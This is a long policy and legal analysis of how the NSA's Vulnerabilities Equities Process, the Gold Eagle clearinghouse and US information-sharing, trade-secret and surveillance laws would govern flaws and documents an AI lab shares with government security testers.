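In October 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Vendors had fixed some of the remaining 9% before the agency notified them, and the agency had kept the others for national security reasons.

Critics saw several gaps in the NSA's claim about the percentage of flaws it disclosed. The agency did not say when it disclosed them, so it could have used them for years first. It did not give the total number of flaws. It also counted every flaw equally, although an agency choosing which ones to keep would keep the most useful.

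In 2016, Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who later became a strategist at CISA, estimated that the US government probably kept only a few new zero-days each year and held dozens altogether, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands many people imagined.

The first official count came out in early 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that 39 flaws were disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had decided in earlier years to keep. The office does not know how many of the 39 flaws the vendors patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. No figures for a later year appear to be public.

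The document omits the figure a lab would most want, the number of flaws the government kept. The 2015 percentage allows a rough guess. If the 29 new disclosures were 91% of that year's new submissions, the agencies submitted about 32 flaws and kept about three. If the 29 were half of the submissions, they kept another 29.

The lower guess fits Healey's estimate fairly well. A 2017 RAND study of one set of zero-days found that they lasted about seven years on average before someone disclosed them or a new version of the product happened to remove them. A government that kept three flaws a year for seven years each would hold about 21 at any time, and one that kept five a year would hold about 35.

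A withholding rate of 9% would also be lower than the one in five assumed in the earlier invented example. At 9%, a lab with a clean report would have about a 21% chance of still having a serious flaw, compared with about 26% in that example and 17% with a completely honest assessor. But official figures cover only the flaws that agencies put through the process, and the 9% could easily include the most dangerous ones.

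The government can also change the share of flaws it keeps. Congress has put only the VEP's reporting requirement into law, so an administration can rewrite the rest if it notifies the intelligence committees. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that the government would keep a flaw unless it had a reason to disclose it. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 figures, complained that the public still can't tell how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones.

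### Two Windows flaws

The NSA has kept some flaws it found in Windows and disclosed others. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a flaw in the way Windows checked digital certificates, which prove that a website or program comes from the company it claims to. It also let Microsoft credit it by name for the first time.

The mathematics is related to that of Dual_EC_DRBG. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a company has a secret number *d* and publishes the point *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a standard starting point that everyone shares. Windows checked that a certificate contained a trusted company's *Q*, but not that it used the standard *G*. An attacker could therefore set *G* equal to *Q* and use 1 as the secret number. Since 1 × *Q* = *Q*, the forged certificate matched the trusted one, and Windows would accept the attacker's program as the company's own.

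This flaw would have been very useful to a spy agency, so its disclosure is evidence that the defenders can win. The NSA may have disclosed it partly because the American military uses Windows too, and because a forgery this simple was unlikely to stay secret for long. The agency also had a reason to publicise a case that made it look good.

The NSA needed the publicity partly because of EternalBlue, an attack on Windows file sharing. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen it. Microsoft released a patch that March, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. Many organisations had not installed the patch by May, when the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers, including those of British hospitals.

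RAND's 2017 study suggests that outsiders disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days each year. If that rate held, they would disclose about a third of it within seven years. An agency deciding whether to keep a single flaw can reasonably expect that nobody else will find it this year, but if it keeps many flaws for several years, it will sometimes be wrong.

Healey and Daniel (2026) point out in *After the Flood* that the pressure to disclose sometimes comes from the NSA's own hackers, who thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor. Their judgment might be some help to a lab that used the affected product.

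### Four findings from one assessment

Suppose the NSA tests a lab and finds four weaknesses: a zero-day in server software that thousands of organisations use, badly configured storage for the model weights, a bug in the lab's own code, and a help desk that resets passwords for any caller who gives an employee number.

The zero-day in the server software clearly qualifies for the VEP. The testers report it to the secretariat, and the NSA recommends keeping it secret because a foreign ministry runs the same software. Commerce and Homeland Security object because many American companies run it too. The experts can't agree, so the board votes. If the NSA wins, the flaw stays secret for at least a year, and the lab may keep running the software without knowing about the flaw.

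The board also has options in between disclosing a flaw and hiding it completely. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, or advise selected organisations on protecting themselves without describing it. The lab might then be told, without explanation, to put the server behind a second gateway. That would be a decent result for the lab if its engineers followed advice they couldn't evaluate.

**The weight store.** Any employee's account can read the folder that holds the weights. The charter excludes misconfigurations from review, which makes sense for a process about products, since a misconfiguration has no vendor to notify. But it also means that no other department hears about the problem and no deadline applies. Only the agency's agreement with the lab, or its good faith, would make the testers report it. An agency would normally have no reason to hide a misconfiguration, but one that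 wanted the weights would find this the most useful of the four discoveries.

If the testers find a bug in the lab's own code, such as a program that checks who may load the weights, the lab is the vendor. Because the lab doesn't know about the bug, it seems to qualify for review. Read literally, the charter would let ten departments discuss whether to tell the lab, even though the lab invited the testers to look for bugs. In practice the NSA would probably just tell the lab, since a bug that exists only inside one American company is of little use for foreign intelligence. The decision is harder if the same code is part of a product, such as a programming tool that engineers in other countries install.

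**The help desk.** The charter's broad wording could perhaps stretch to cover a weak staff procedure, but every step of the process assumes a product, a vendor and a patch. A help desk has none of these, so how the agency handled this weakness would also depend on the agreement.

The process would therefore review the zero-day and perhaps the bug, but not the everyday mistakes that make up most findings in a first assessment.

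### Telling the lab and telling the vendor

If the board votes to disclose the zero-day, the NSA tells the software's maker. The charter gives the lab no right to hear about it at the same time, although the testers found it on the lab's machines. The lab would have to wait, like everybody else, for a patch that might come late. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports a March 2026 finding by the security firm Mandiant that patches came an average of seven days after attackers had begun exploiting a flaw.

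An agency could also tell the lab about a flaw but not the vendor. The lab could then switch the software off, and the NSA could still use the flaw against the foreign ministry. This may appeal to both the lab and the agency, but the lab could still be at risk because its cloud provider, law firm and equipment suppliers may run the same software, and an intruder can reach the lab through any of them. Other labs would also stay exposed.

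The compromise also depends on the lab keeping the flaw secret. Once the lab tells the vendor, the flaw counts as publicly known and the board has nothing left to decide. An agency that wanted to keep the flaw would have to classify it or get the lab to sign a nondisclosure agreement. A lab should be very wary if testers bring up classification or a nondisclosure agreement only after they have found something.

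A lab will want the testers to sign its own confidentiality agreement, but careless wording could harm the lab. The charter recognises that agreements with private companies and foreign governments can limit what the US government may disclose. Zero Day reports that flaws an agency buys under a nondisclosure agreement, or gets from a foreign partner under a memorandum of understanding, skip the review, though the agency still has to report them to the board's chair. If a lab made the NSA promise to tell nobody about anything it found, the agency could use that as an excuse to keep a zero-day out of the review. The agreement should protect the lab's secrets while letting either side report a product's flaws to its maker.

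### Too many flaws for a monthly board

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious ones. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that the number of flaws published each month doubled in 2026, and that half of those AI discovered let an attacker run code on somebody else's machine. Markovic's figures come from the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which also links AI to a change in the pace of exploitation.

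The VEP dates from a time when finding a good zero-day took an expert weeks or months. The board disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. If the NSA's own AI tools found 2,000 qualifying flaws a year, an invented but modest number, the secretariat would receive eight every business day and the board would face about 167 at each monthly meeting. Ten departments could not properly debate that many, so the NSA's recommendation or the default would decide most cases. Healey and Daniel argue that the large number of flaws found by AI requires changes to the process.

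When flaws are easy to find, an agency should in theory be willing to disclose more of them. It loses less by giving up one way into the foreign ministry if it can find another next week. A secret flaw is also less likely to stay secret, because a rival's model may find it too. One of the sources told Reuters, in the story that Geo News carried, that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, an American agency that finds a flaw with an ordinary frontier model has perhaps three months before China could find it the same way.

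A well-advised lab will run carefully hardened products. As vendors fix the easy flaws, the ones left in these products become rarer and more valuable, which gives an agency more reason to keep them.

### Gold Eagle

In mid-July 2026 the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 had called for. The Treasury runs it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Closed models such as Mythos help find the flaws, and a team of industry and government engineers sorts the results and works on fixes.

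Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs for its CERT Coordination Center. The centre has spent decades passing reports of flaws from the people who find them to the companies that can fix them. It normally tells the vendor and publishes the flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists.

Nothing the government has published appears to prevent a flaw that a lab or researcher sends to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse from reaching the government's hackers. The NSA and Cyber Command both belong to the Pentagon, which supports the clearinghouse, and the June order gave the NSA a part in setting it up. The VEP charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge of" a flaw that isn't public, which might cover a report that reached Gold Eagle before the vendor. But the government has explained very little about how the clearinghouse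 works, and Cybersecurity Dive found experts still guessing about it a month after the launch.

The centre's usual deadline would limit the harm. An offensive unit that saw a report could use the flaw only until vendors fixed it and their customers installed the fix. That might still be long enough, because attackers can now use AI to build a working exploit within minutes, and a spy who gets into a network in the first week can install a backdoor before the patch arrives.

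Foreign hackers are the more certain danger. Moussouris called a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries". She also doubted that the CERT Coordination Center had enough analysts, so reports could sit for weeks or months. Alex Stamos, security chief at the firm Corridor, thought the private sector was doing the job well and the government did not need to step in. Moussouris and others thought the clearinghouse could still help by removing duplicate reports and telling companies which patches to install first.

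Officials told The Record that Gold Eagle depended on a 2015 information-sharing law. The law also shields companies from liability when they share threat information, and it was due to expire that September. Submission is voluntary, so a lab that finds a flaw in another company's product can report it directly to the maker. For an ordinary flaw, it is safer to tell the maker first and the clearinghouse second. There is more reason to involve a national coordinator early when a flaw affects hundreds of products at once.

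### The cryptography findings

While testing unreleased models in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei reports that the labs had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They reported the weaknesses to the government, according to their joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The NSA then had to decide what to do with them.

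The pause the NSA requested had put Anthropic's cryptography research on hold since October, according to Reuters' sources, and Google's almost stopped in November. VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs complied, but Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the New York Times' account that the agency also wanted any further research limited to a small team working closely with it.

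The public heard of the problem on Wednesday 2 December, when the NSA called for an immediate speed-up in replacing older encryption and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Eight large technology companies backed the call. In a separate statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office denied any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how serious the problem was, while Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

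OpenAI and Anthropic tried to calm people with a joint statement on Saturday. They wrote that the weaknesses had always existed and did not affect NIST's newer standards, which the agency designed to withstand quantum computers. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and both planned to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. They won't publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

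This is encouraging in one respect. The NSA breaks codes, yet it told everyone, including the governments it spies on, to stop using weak ones. VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than the companies had expected. The agency behaved much better here than when it defended Dual_EC_DRBG.

But a codebreaking agency loses less by giving a warning than it might seem. New encryption protects only new messages, so an agency that recorded old ones could still decrypt them if the weaknesses led to a practical attack. The agency also kept the details from the public. It asked private researchers to stop, and there is no sign that its own codebreakers stopped. This may have been sensible, since publishing the method would help China too, but it would also suit an agency that wanted to be the only one continuing the work.

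It is unclear whether the findings went through the VEP. The process would suit them poorly because no single vendor can patch a weakness in mathematics. The charter directs agencies to report flaws in NSA-approved cryptography to the NSA, which then submits them to the board. The process also has no role for the company that made the discovery, so at least part of the labs' consultation with the government must have taken place outside it.

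Several labs had found weaknesses separately, and the NSA could expect more people to find them soon, so it had little to gain by staying silent. A tester who finds a zero-day inside a lab may be the only person who knows about it, so the agency would be much more tempted to keep it secret. The December warning is therefore weak evidence of what the NSA would do after a lab assessment.

The first look and security clearances that the NSA was considering could strengthen its position. Reuters reported that the agency was also weighing limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI, and had already sent its proposed rules to the companies. A clearance requirement would be the tightest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the export and use of strong encryption. A first look would resemble China's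 system, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes as a pipeline that channels new flaws to the state. The state then reports each flaw to the developer or keeps it.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is probably right over a few years, but even a few months' advantage in code-breaking can be very valuable to an intelligence agency. Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause.

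### Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain's GCHQ described its equities process in November 2018, and the Canadian and Australian signals intelligence agencies published theirs in 2019. All three disclose flaws by default, with exceptions for intelligence value. Each agency makes the decision largely on its own, while the American board at least includes the departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Energy, which have fewer reasons to want a flaw kept secret.

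In Britain, technical experts review a flaw first, and a board within GCHQ takes the harder cases. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's public defensive arm, chairs a committee above the board. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge from outside the agency, oversees the process and can examine its decisions, a check that the US lacks. In Australia, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can inspect the agency's records. The US relies on a classified annual report to two congressional committees, and Wyden's office says the report doesn't let the committees oversee the process properly.

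None of the three allies appears to publish how many flaws it keeps, and none gives companies tested by its agency a say in which ones it keeps. But if a lab suspected British testers of withholding a zero-day, an independent judge could at least ask to see the file.

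## What the law lets agencies do with information a lab volunteers

Before a test, a lab will probably give the agency some documents to save the testers from finding the information themselves. US law protects such documents fairly well against publication, but much less well against use by the receiving agency. This is partly because of what companies asked for. When Congress was writing the oldest of the information-sharing rules, companies worried about embarrassing and costly freedom-of-information requests, and about antitrust and civil lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

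### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law on which Gold Eagle depends, covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". PolicyRisk's *§650 Definitions*, which reprints the key terms, defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, a way around a security control, or the harm an attack did. A vulnerability can be any feature of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a control. The badly configured weight store and the careless help desk from the earlier example would both count, though the VEP would not review the first and probably would not review the second.

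The government can use what companies share only for purposes that the U.S. Code lists:

- cybersecurity, and identifying threats or vulnerabilities
- dealing with specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm
- protecting children from serious threats
- preventing or prosecuting certain crimes, including fraud, hacking, espionage and trade-secret theft

The Act forbids all other uses, including foreign intelligence, so if a lab reported a zero-day under the Act, the NSA could not lawfully use it to spy on a foreign ministry. The Act is stricter on this point than the VEP, which lets officials vote to keep a flaw for that purpose.

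A government lawyer could argue, though, that breaking into a Chinese hacking group's server to stop an attack serves a "cybersecurity purpose", since the term means protecting an information system and the definition does not say how. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* also provides that nothing in the Act is to "affect the conduct of authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities". On a broad reading, this clause would remove the ban on other uses for the agencies most likely to want them. It more plausibly means that the Act does not restrict the agencies' separate collection, since otherwise the ban would do very little. But a lab would be relying on an interpretation that the NSA's own lawyers might not share.

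Companies send indicators to the Department of Homeland Security, which must automatically pass them on to all the "appropriate Federal entities". The U.S. Code lists seven: the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Congress barred the president from letting the NSA run its own intake system, but the agency can still get copies through the Defense Department. A lab that distrusts the NSA may therefore gain very little by reporting a weakness to a civilian agency instead.

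The lab can't fix this by attaching conditions. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* requires a company that receives an indicator to obey any lawful restrictions the sender puts on it, but does not require federal agencies to do so. The Act does leave contracts intact, so a lab can negotiate stricter terms separately.

The law gives labs stronger protection against everyone else. The government must withhold shared indicators from freedom-of-information requests, and sharing them does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection. Regulators can't use the indicators to take action against a company's "lawful activities", so a regulator that thinks a company has broken the law could argue that the bar doesn't apply. Regulators can also draw on the indicators when writing cybersecurity regulations.

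Officials who knowingly and wilfully break the rules face unspecified sanctions. The U.S. Code requires inspectors general to report to Congress every two years on whether agencies used shared data appropriately, and the public can read the unclassified part of the report. The Act protects companies from lawsuits for sharing data, but it does not let them sue the government for misusing it.

### Whether the 2015 Act is in force

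The Act was in force after 30 September 2026. The latest stopgap funding bill moved its end date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026), so on 5 December it had six days left. The Act first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short-term funding bills (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). It has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026).

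Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a longer renewal. He wants it to include a ban on government pressure over online speech. Banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November to extend the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

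Information a lab shares while the Act is in force stays protected after the Act expires. Information shared while the Act has lapsed would not have its protection unless Congress made the next renewal retroactive, as one Senate bill would have done for the 2025 lapse. A lab planning to hand over a security report in mid-December should therefore check whether the Act will still be in force.

The uncertainty seems to have done only modest harm so far. Michael Daniel, who now leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share. He also wanted Congress to add definitions for threats such as distillation attacks. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advises companies unsure whether the Act fully covers Gold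 Eagle to consider other protections, such as contract terms.

### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

A lab can also ask CISA to treat a document as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), a status Congress created in 2002. PCII covers non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure, including past and planned security tests.

An AI lab may not count as critical infrastructure. The definition in eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* covers systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. A lab's data centres might qualify if hospitals and banks depended on its models. But stealing a copy of the weights leaves the lab's own copy working, so a plan for guarding the weights fits the definition poorly.

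To get protection, the lab has to mark the document with a set statement, certify that the information isn't normally public, and send it to CISA's programme office or a federal employee designated by the programme's manager. A lab could easily make the mistake of sending the document straight to the NSA's testers, in which case it gets no protection unless one of them is a designee.

Under the U.S. Code (2024), officials need the lab's written consent to use a protected document for anything outside the law's purposes, except in criminal investigations or to inform Congress and its auditors. The list of purposes begins with the security of critical infrastructure but ends with "other informational purpose", which is uncomfortably vague. CISA can give the document to employees of other federal agencies for those purposes, probably including the NSA.

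An official who knowingly discloses protected information without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be removed from their job, but the lab can't sue under this law. The rules require CISA to tell the lab if its document is lost or leaked, unless doing so would harm a national security interest. Because of that exception, a lab worried about an intelligence agency may never learn of the leaks that would concern it most.

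### Trade secrets and freedom of information

The Trade Secrets Act is a criminal law that applies to nearly all federal employees, whether or not the lab has marked its documents. The act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, makes it an offence for an official to disclose information learned on the job "to any extent not authorized by law". The text, as reprinted by PolicyRisk, covers trade secrets, processes, operations and apparatus, which would include most of what a lab hands over. Only federal prosecutors can bring a case.

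The Trade Secrets Act gives a lab limited protection because it punishes only disclosure. An NSA analyst who used a lab's network map to plan an operation, and showed the map to nobody, would not break it. The Act also allows any disclosure that another law authorises, and many laws authorise agencies to share information with one another. In a legal opinion on confidential export-control data, the Justice Department concluded that the Paperwork Reduction Act authorised Commerce to give most of the data to other federal agencies.

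Freedom-of-information law matters only if an outsider requests the information a lab has volunteered. It has exemptions for confidential commercial information and classified records. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A lab should therefore get that promise in writing. These exemptions let an agency withhold the information from the public, but they don't stop the agency from using it.

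### Research agreements and non-disclosure agreements

Federal laboratories can sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies. The law governing these agreements bars the government from disclosing trade secrets and confidential business information that a company provides under them. It also lets the agency protect the results of the joint research for up to five years. A joint study of attacks on data centres could qualify, but an ordinary security test may not count as research. As with the Trade Secrets Act, the ban covers only disclosure, so the parties would have to write any limits on use into the agreement.

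A non-disclosure agreement can restrict the NSA more than any of these laws. It can say that the agency may use a document only to help the lab, list who can see it and set a date for returning it. Even a senior official may lack the authority to sign, in which case the agreement doesn't bind the government, so the lab has to check. Federal law also restricts when agencies can destroy official records, so the testers may not be able to lawfully keep a promise to delete everything after the test. A lab could avoid this problem by letting the testers read documents at its offices without taking copies.

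### The wording in Executive Order 14409

Section 3(b)(ii) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, calls for "appropriate" protections when developers give the government early access to models. These protections include rules on use, which are valuable because most of the confidentiality laws above restrict only disclosure. But the order doesn't define "appropriate," and the framework that should define it is unpublished.

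The wording also applies only to access to covered frontier models. It would not apply to a network diagram that a lab gave the NSA for a security test, even if the lab had also given the NSA a model.

A lab could not sue under the order if the NSA ignored these requirements, because under Section 5(c) the order gives no one an enforceable right. The lab might still be able to sue over a signed agreement that repeated the requirements, since Section 5(c) does not cancel contracts.

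### Three documents

Suppose a lab gives the NSA a network diagram, a list of the employees with access to the weights, and a private firm's report on a penetration test (a trial break-in). The lab has no agreement with the agency, and the 2015 Act is in force. The table gives the most likely answers, but no court appears to have ruled on a case like this.

| Document | Could the NSA use it for intelligence? | Could the NSA pass it on? | Could the NSA keep it? |
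|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration-test report | Probably not, if the lab shared it under the 2015 Act; otherwise probably yes | Yes; the Act favours wide sharing within the government | Yes, for a limited time if shared under the Act |
| Network diagram | Probably yes, except for parts that the Act covers | Yes, to agencies with an official need for it | Yes |
| Staff list | Probably yes, within the limits on collecting intelligence about Americans | Yes, but privacy law may restrict it | Yes, within the same limits |

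**The penetration-test report** has the best protection because it consists mostly of vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them. The lab would do best to send it through the Homeland Security system, even if the NSA is the intended reader. If the lab emailed it straight to the NSA, it would generally lose the Act's protection against lawsuits, and it would be open to dispute whether the lab had shared the report under the Act at all.

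The Act covers only information needed to identify a threat or weakness, and most of the network diagram describes machines that work as they should. The Act might therefore protect the part that shows an unguarded server but not the rest. PCII status would be a better fit for the whole diagram, if CISA accepted that the lab was critical infrastructure.

**The staff list** is the least protected of the documents, although an intelligence service might find it the most useful. It doesn't describe a vulnerability, and the Act requires companies to remove personal details that aren't directly related to a threat before sharing. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies do with files on citizens and permanent residents, but it has many exceptions and doesn't cover the lab's other foreign employees. The rules for intelligence collection would mostly determine whether the NSA could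 use the list to approach one of those employees. The lab could instead give the testers job titles and account numbers, which are enough for most tests.

These laws mostly protect what the lab hands over. If the NSA's testers draw their own map of the network, it is not clear that the lab has "shared" the map under the 2015 Act, and the PCII law expressly lets agencies use information they lawfully obtain in other ways. That map would probably be better than the lab's diagram. Only a signed agreement that treats the testers' findings as the lab's confidential information would clearly limit how the agency used the map.

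### What a lab could do about misuse

The US government has sovereign immunity, which means nobody can sue it without its consent. Congress has consented to several kinds of lawsuit, and a lab's complaint would have to fit one of them.

If the lab had an agreement, it could claim damages for breach in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally can't order the NSA to give a document back or stop using it. The lab would also have to prove how much it had lost, which would be hard if the harm was that some analysts now knew how its network worked.

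A lab might also argue that the government had taken its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto objected to how the Environmental Protection Agency used and disclosed data it had submitted. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, and that Monsanto could have a claim for data submitted while the law explicitly guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data submitted without that guarantee. A lab that volunteers documents under an informal understanding is in the weaker position.

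A lab can ask a federal court to review an agency's decision to disclose the lab's information, but this can prevent the disclosure only if the lab learns of the decision in time. The Supreme Court allowed such review in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), while ruling that companies can't sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act. A lab may also be able to seek damages under the Federal Tort Claims Act. In 2005 a federal appeals court let a drug company pursue such a claim after the Food and Drug Administration put the company's trade secrets on a public website. *Exceptions to Prohibitions, 18 U.S.C. § 1833* exempts lawful government activity from the modern trade-secret statute, which companies use against thieves and rivals.

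These cases all involved agencies that acted more or less in the open. An intelligence agency would probably classify any operation that used a lab's documents, so the lab might never find out. If the lab did find out and sued, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security.

In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors fighting the Pentagon over a cancelled stealth aircraft said that it had withheld information they needed. Secrecy prevented a court from testing that defence, so the Supreme Court left both sides as they were before the suit. The same outcome in a dispute between a lab and the NSA would let the agency keep the lab's documents and leave the lab without a remedy.

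Since 1876 the Supreme Court has refused to hear lawsuits over secret espionage agreements. A lab's testing contract isn't one of those, but the government might argue that the same rule applies if the contract itself were classified. The lab should insist on an unclassified agreement, even if some of the work under it is secret.

A lab could also complain to an inspector general or a congressional committee. They could look at files that a court might never see, but they couldn't pay the lab or order the agency to delete its map.

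### The FTC's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. It also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

This gives a lab a new reason to be careful about what it puts in writing. The 2015 Act would limit the FTC's use of a report obtained through the sharing system, but it wouldn't stop the FTC from demanding the lab's own copy. PCII status might help more, because it bars the use of a protected document in civil lawsuits, and the regulations extend this to copies the company keeps. It is less clear that PCII status would defeat a subpoena issued before a lawsuit began.

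No lab appears to have said publicly that the FTC's demands made it share less. Anthropic and OpenAI worked closely with the government on the cryptography findings that autumn, though those findings concerned weaknesses in widely used encryption, not in the companies' own defences. A lab under investigation will probably be slower to volunteer its own security weaknesses. It may have its lawyers commission the next penetration test so that the report is legally privileged, and then show the NSA only what the testers need.

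## Do limits on collecting against US persons protect American labs?

A defender of agency testing can also appeal to surveillance law, which restricts American spying on "US persons", a category that includes American companies. On this argument, the NSA could not lawfully exploit what its testers learn, for example by copying a lab's weights through an open route they found or tapping the phones of employees on a staff list they saw.

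These limits largely protect American labs when the target is an American company or employee. But labs also employ foreigners, serve foreign customers and run the same software as foreign governments, and the limits protect them much less in those cases.

### Who counts as a US person

The main surveillance statute, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), has a definition of "US person" that covers citizens, permanent residents, associations with a substantial number of such members, and companies incorporated in the United States. It excludes companies that are themselves arms of a foreign government. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reprints the definition in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

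Whether a company counts as a US person depends on where it is incorporated, not on who works there or owns shares in it. A lab incorporated in Delaware is a US person even if most of its researchers are foreign. The Defense Department's rules exclude companies incorporated abroad, even those wholly owned by an American company, so the lab's British subsidiary is not a US person.

A lab's status as a US person doesn't extend to its employees. A Canadian employee with a green card is a US person, but one on a work visa is not.

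### What the rules do with consent

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs most of the intelligence collection that FISA does not, including much of the NSA's work abroad. It lets agencies collect, keep and share information about US persons only in listed categories and under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. Agencies can't collect foreign intelligence inside the United States in order to learn about Americans' domestic activities. If a method would require a warrant in a criminal case, the Attorney General must also find probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

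The NSA must follow procedures that the Defense Department issued under the order and rewrote in 2016. Under them, a unit may collect information about a US person only if it needs that information for an authorised mission. A separate annex covers signals intelligence.

The limits allow agencies to collect information about a US person with that person's consent. An American lab that invites the NSA in therefore gives it a lawful ground to map the lab's network. Without that consent, the NSA would need a court order, which it almost certainly couldn't get.

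The lab keeps some protection when it consents. Volunteered information counts as "collected" under the department's procedures, so the limits on keeping and sharing it still apply. But these limits are loose enough to let the agency use the information for other authorised missions, and a unit generally has up to five years to decide whether it can keep what it received. The NSA might also treat the test as cybersecurity work, which has its own rules, so the agreement should name the rules that apply and limit the lab's consent to the test.

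The lab can consent for itself, but it is less clear that it can consent for its employees. The agency may not need their consent, because the procedures also let a unit collect information on US persons it reasonably believes could become intelligence sources, to judge whether they are suitable. An American engineer who regularly meets Chinese officials at conferences could fit that category.

These rules apply only to information that identifies a US person. A note describing a flaw in a brand of firewall doesn't identify anyone at the lab, so the testers' colleagues can read it freely. An agency can share other findings in much the same way by replacing the lab's name with "a US company". Intelligence reports routinely hide Americans' names like this, which protects the lab's identity but leaves the finding useful.

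### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of FISA lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications by compelling American phone, email and cloud companies to help. Unlike the rest of FISA, it doesn't require a separate court order for each target. The agency picks a phone number or email address, and the company hands over the messages.

According to ODNI, a target must not be a US person, must be reasonably believed to be outside the United States, and must be likely to have or communicate foreign intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the categories of intelligence each year. So far these have been foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, the drug trade.

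The statute also bans "reverse targeting", or targeting a foreigner abroad to spy on a particular person in the United States. The NSA couldn't lawfully target a researcher in London to read the email of a colleague in San Francisco.

The court also approves minimisation procedures, which limit how agencies keep and share information about US persons. Information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it *relates* to national defence or foreign affairs, but information about a US person must be *necessary* to national defence or foreign affairs. In February 2025 the court refused to approve the drug category until the NSA and CIA had written the stricter test into their procedures.

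Section 702's ban on targeting US persons does little to protect the data an American lab holds for foreign customers. The NSA may not target the lab itself, but it may target those customers, and the programme works by making US companies such as Google and Microsoft hand over foreigners' messages. If a foreign ministry's staff use a lab's chatbot, the NSA may target them, and the lab's American incorporation doesn't shield their conversations. In 2024 Congress widened the kinds of company that must help, which makes it more likely that a lab is one of them.

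### Section 702 in December 2026

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026 along with the rest of FISA's Title VII, but the NSA can still use it because existing orders run until their own end dates (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The court had approved another year of collection in March, so agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

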